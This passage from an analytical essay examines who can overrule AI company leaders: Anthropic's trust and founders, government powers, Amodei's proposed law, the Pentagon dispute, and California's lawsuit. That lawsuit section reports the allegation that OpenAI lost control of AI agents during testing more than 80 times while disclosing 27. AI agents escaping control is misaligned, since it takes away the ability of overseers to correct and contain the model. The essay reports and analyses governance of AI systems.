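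In one way, though, Anthropic's staff are stronger than OpenAI's were. In 2023 OpenAI's employees had to threaten to quit, and nobody could be sure how many meant it. If a dispute at Anthropic depended on the designated director, employees could protect Amodei by voting and keep their jobs, so the directors could not treat their opposition as a bluff.

Anthropic's suppliers of computing power are less dangerous to it than Microsoft was to OpenAI, mainly because there are several of them and none could cut Anthropic off as completely. Google, however, has its own AI laboratory and could offer jobs to many of the staff. A new chief executive would also not need to raise money from investors in the first week. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private share sale alongside it, more than the roughly $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments that fall due in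 the year from 30 September.

Anthropic's position is more worrying after that first year. It has commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and its suppliers are also lenders and shareholders. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of rent for equipment. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, but the rate is 13 percent on those issued during what the contract calls a breach period. Some of Google's funding depends on revenue targets, so if customers left during a leadership crisis, that money could become harder to get without anyone at Google making a threat. Zinner points out that the existence of such rights is not evidence that a supplier has ever used them to pressure the company.

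Anthropic's ordinary investors have slightly more formal influence than OpenAI's had in 2023, because they share 49.9 percent of the general vote, but they cannot outvote the founders or choose the trust's directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some protection from shareholder lawsuits. But the share price would fall publicly, so every employee who owned shares would know by how much.

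The trustees might struggle most to get information. They often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety, a person familiar with the matter told Weinberg and Pau. The charter in force before the listing also required Anthropic to warn them before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. OpenAI's directors had no comparable outside group watching them. But a notice rule covers only the events it lists, and trustees at a meeting hear mostly what managers choose to present. Frazier found no explicit requirement in the prospectus that executives defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Murati and Sutskever brought their complaints to OpenAI's directors, and Anthropic's trustees would probably also depend on someone senior coming forward.

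The outcome would therefore depend largely on the other six founders. If four of them wanted Amodei gone, a dismissal would probably hold, because they would control the Class F share and the trustees would have allies whom the staff already trusted. If all six backed him, the trustees would be asking the staff to follow a new chief executive against the people who built the company, and the founders would have several ways to resist. The trustees would probably lose unless they had evidence of something serious enough to split the staff.

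### Founders who openly keep control

Other AI companies do not claim to have such a check. Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 15 percent of Meta but controls more than half of its votes, so he can replace any directors who try to dismiss him. SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave Musk super-voting shares before its listing in June 2026. In 2025, 41 percent of companies going public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years.

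Sutskever and Murati, two of the people closest to Altman's firing, have each founded an AI company since then. Fried and Reiter note that neither founder gave outside guardians of a mission power over investors, the way OpenAI did.

One advantage of this openness is that nobody could mistake Zuckerberg's position for a safeguard. Legislators know that if they want someone to be able to overrule him, they will have to arrange it themselves. A check that fails in an emergency can do harm beforehand if people have relied on it. Altman told audiences in 2023 that his board could fire him, and some of them may have worried less as a result.

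But Anthropic has been fairly candid as well, at least since it filed its prospectus. It told investors that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, and it has called the trust an experiment from the start. For three years, the public was less well informed about the override. The agreements are now available, so people can judge the trust for themselves, and a weak check that they can judge is better than none. Anthropic's trustees could remove Amodei if his co-founders turned against him or his staff stopped defending him, whereas Zuckerberg would still have the votes to stay at Meta even if he lost the confidence of every director and employee.

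## Can governments overrule the heads of AI companies?

In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Altman conceded that his board could not fire him in practice. He also said that "no company should be making these decisions" and that governments needed to put "rules of the road" in place. He said he was willing to be misunderstood, and expected people like the investor Marc Andreessen to accuse him of seeking regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain.

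A government has an advantage that OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023, though only if it passes and enforces a law. The staff could threaten to move to Microsoft and leave the directors with an empty company, but a law that applied to OpenAI would have applied to the same people at Microsoft.

### Four powers and the law behind them

A government can set rules in advance, block a training run or release, sue after something goes wrong, or remove the person in charge. The United States has developed some of these powers much more than others.

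| Power | What exists in December 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Setting rules in advance | State transparency laws: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois | They mostly make companies disclose risks, and federal testing is voluntary |
| Blocking a training run or release | No general federal power, though a court can order a company to stop an unlawful practice | Someone must first persuade a judge |
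| Suing afterwards | State consumer protection and public nuisance law, and product liability | The harm has usually happened already |
| Removing a person | A court can bar someone from running a listed company under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 | It applies to securities fraud, not to dangerous AI |

The state laws differ in whom they cover. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares these laws and bills up to June 2026. It finds disagreement over key definitions and scope, details that have often held up legislation.

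Governments' weakest power over the heads of AI companies is the power to remove them, which is the closest to what OpenAI's board used. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued Musk for misleading Tesla's shareholders and asked a court to bar him from running any listed company. He settled within days, giving up the chairmanship for three years but staying on as chief executive. Amodei has been open to the same kind of lawsuit since Anthropic listed its shares, and Altman will be if OpenAI lists. But a chief executive could take enormous risks with an AI model without misleading shareholders, and so without giving grounds for such a lawsuit.

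Bank regulators can remove an executive whose dishonesty or persistent disregard for safe practice endangers a bank, even if the bank's board is happy with that person. A similar power over AI companies would fit the problem better, but Congress has not created one, and the main industry proposals do not include one.

### What Amodei proposed

By June 2026 Amodei thought transparency laws were no longer enough. He compared advanced AI to aircraft and wanted a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. He wanted mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

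In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and on 30 November he outlined a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists the law's five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a limit on how fast AI is used to improve AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. The government could block training it considered too risky. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and would delay large benefits.

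Embedded evaluators would help with the lack of information that hampered OpenAI's directors in 2023. Evaluators with an employee's access could see much for themselves, and the chief executive could not remove them by winning a fight with the board.

But a government that detects a danger may lack the power to stop it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an earlier proposal under which a federal centre would have to test each model before release but could not block it. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Such a rule restrains a company only to the extent that the government has enough skilled staff to finish testing on time. Amodei's version is stronger because it includes a power to refuse release. It still would not let the government remove a chief executive, just as the FAA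 can ground an aircraft but cannot dismiss the head of the company that built it.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period, between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to require. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, so investors did not immediately punish the delay. These steps may well be costly, but since Anthropic chose them, it can also drop them.

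### Who supported him, and the charge of regulatory capture

Altman, Hassabis and Musk all backed the September call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). That same month, Altman argued in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people could control it, and that AI companies needed common standards. He was describing a standard OpenAI would apply to itself until someone else had the authority to apply it.

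Supporting a slowdown commits a chief executive to much less than supporting a particular law. The November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), an article in the conservative magazine National Review.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Leading companies could support strict rules partly to keep out competitors, because testing and audits cost a similar amount for companies of very different sizes. If they cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of it on them, while a startup with $100 million would spend half. Sacks had made the same accusation in October 2025, when Anthropic was still asking mainly for transparency, so he was not reacting only to the details of the new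 plan.

The charge is weaker against the waiting period. The company with the strongest model gains the most from using it to build the next one, so it would lose the most by waiting. A law could also exempt startups that are nowhere near the most advanced models. How much the plan would favour Anthropic depends on thresholds that Congress has not written.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants companies to be liable for the damage their products do, and opposes making them seek approval first. The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover AI, start to apply on 9 December. Liability avoids giving officials a veto over research, but it requires an identifiable victim, a court that can trace the harm to a company, and a company rich enough to pay. It is poorly suited to the irreversible accidents that Altman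 and Amodei warn about, because no payment could undo them.

Critics who favour regulation have a different objection. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. Karpf doesn't think the industry should police itself, or that Amodei should have so much power. This objection is a good reason for legislators to take advice from other people, but not to reject embedded evaluators or a waiting period.

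### What the companies did when there was a bill

Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that he favored creating an agency to license the most capable AI systems. TIME reported the following month that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act, partly by arguing that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high risk. But in May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead, according to The Washington Post.

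The clearest test of the companies' views came in 2024 with SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and would have let the state's attorney general sue them. OpenAI opposed it, and its executive Jason Kwon argued in a letter to the bill's sponsor that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill would slow innovation. Google also objected. Musk publicly supported the bill, even though it would have covered his company xAI.

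Anthropic changed its position during the debate. In July 2024 it asked the sponsor to remove most of the state's power to act before harm occurred and focus on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes, which is close to what Sacks argues now. After the bill was amended, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic later supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which became easier for companies to accept because they focused on transparency.

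By contrast, Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the first large donors to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. He gave the money personally, so the donation is evidence of his own views, not of the company's formal position.

OpenAI asked for a federal licensing agency when nobody was about to create one, then fought a much milder state bill that had a good chance of passing. Companies can have honest reasons to oppose a state bill, since it may be badly written and fifty different state laws would be a burden. Still, Anthropic's record matches its public statements better than OpenAI's does. Anthropic's support for government powers to block training is recent, however, and Congress has not yet put forward a bill that would test it.

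### The Department of Defense and Anthropic

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense. The contract prohibited using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives these dates from the court's opinion.

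Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two separate laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March, calling it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", and ruled in August that it was unlawful. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority thought the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. Anthropic disagreed and was considering a further appeal, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

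The department said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the department within days of Anthropic's refusal.

Hegseth tried to overrule Amodei on two uses of Claude, and in the narrow sense he failed. Anthropic lost the department as a customer, and Hegseth could keep contractors from using Claude in the department's work, but he could not make the company change its restrictions. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might have had to give in.

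### California and OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group, over the July attack on Hugging Face. Bonta had helped negotiate the restructuring that left the Foundation in charge.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments and misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The case relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares.

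The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted every misled customer, the total could be far larger. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged practices, but his most important request is for a court order making the company change those practices. Such an order could overrule Altman on how OpenAI tests its models, though Bonta has not asked the court to remove him.

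OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the detailed reports and stronger safeguards that OpenAI had produced since July. Bonta thinks the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

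The court has not yet decided any of this. Bonta filed almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, which is quick for a case of this size. OpenAI had already changed some of its safeguards by then, and it will keep training models while the case continues. A lawsuit can influence a company before a verdict, because executives must hand over documents and may have to testify, but it would do little to stop a dangerous training run planned for next week.

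### The White House and the companies

The federal government has a system for overseeing advanced AI, but has kept many of its terms secret. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In the October Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner could not tell which models it covered, who had access to the framework, or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments.

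A voluntary test can work much like a licence if companies fear punishment for ignoring the result. The Department of Defense had just shown them one possible punishment. But without seeing the text, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is free to release a model that officials object to.

The public part of the system is milder. It is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September and that Trump described as "morally binding". The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The accord therefore relies partly on boards, although the 2023 OpenAI crisis had already shown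 that an independent board can lose to a chief executive.

The administration has considered more formal oversight. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies with the most advanced models. FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers, can expel firms and bar individuals from the business. An AI version with the same powers could remove a chief executive, but the companies would pay for it and help run it.

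So far, the White House has mostly relied on requests, and the companies have mostly agreed to them. That could be because the requests are reasonable, because the companies are afraid to refuse, or because officials have not asked them to give up much.

### Would government control concentrate power even more?

The case against one person controlling AGI applies to presidents as well as chief executives, since AGI could replace soldiers, police and officials who might refuse an order. A president who could command every AI company might have more power than Altman or Amodei could, because a government also has an army and can imprison people.

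The usual reply is that a democratic government is not one person. Legislatures write the rules, courts can strike down an official's decision, and voters can replace the people in charge. Nobody outside Anthropic voted for Amodei, as he said, and no court reviews his ordinary decisions about what Claude may do.

The Defense Department case supports part of this reply. Anthropic publicly refused the secretary of defence, took him to court and won one of its two cases. It listed its shares two months after losing the other. A company in an authoritarian state could not have expected to do any of that.

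The courts were slow, though, and they disagreed. The department's deadline for removing Claude fell on 2 September, 23 days before the appeals court ruled on its legality. Congress had passed the law in 2018, well before officials thought of using it in a dispute over a supplier's limits on military AI. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that the decision widened the range of conduct that can count as a supply chain risk. Trade groups rarely welcome government power over their members, but the dissenting judge also thought the majority was wrong.

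Hegseth's demand is more troubling than the delay, because he wanted fewer restrictions on using AI for weapons and surveillance, which could help a government concentrate power. People who want governments to overrule AI companies usually imagine officials demanding more caution. Officials could reasonably object to a supplier deciding which lawful military operations an elected government may conduct, but the case shows that state control would not necessarily make AI safer.

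It also exposes the risk that, under Amodei's plan, officials could use the power to block training runs as leverage in other disputes. If the government had been able in February to block Anthropic's next training run, Hegseth would have had a much stronger threat than cancelling a contract.

Legislators could reduce that risk by giving the decision to an agency outside the president's direct control, limiting the agency to published safety criteria and guaranteeing a fast court appeal. But formal independence may not be enough. The federal centre that tests AI models is officially an independent division of the Commerce Department, yet its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

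Elections may change who writes the rules for AI. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, as Parekh notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). Trump will still be president, and his administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. If he vetoed a bill like Amodei's, Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each house to pass it.
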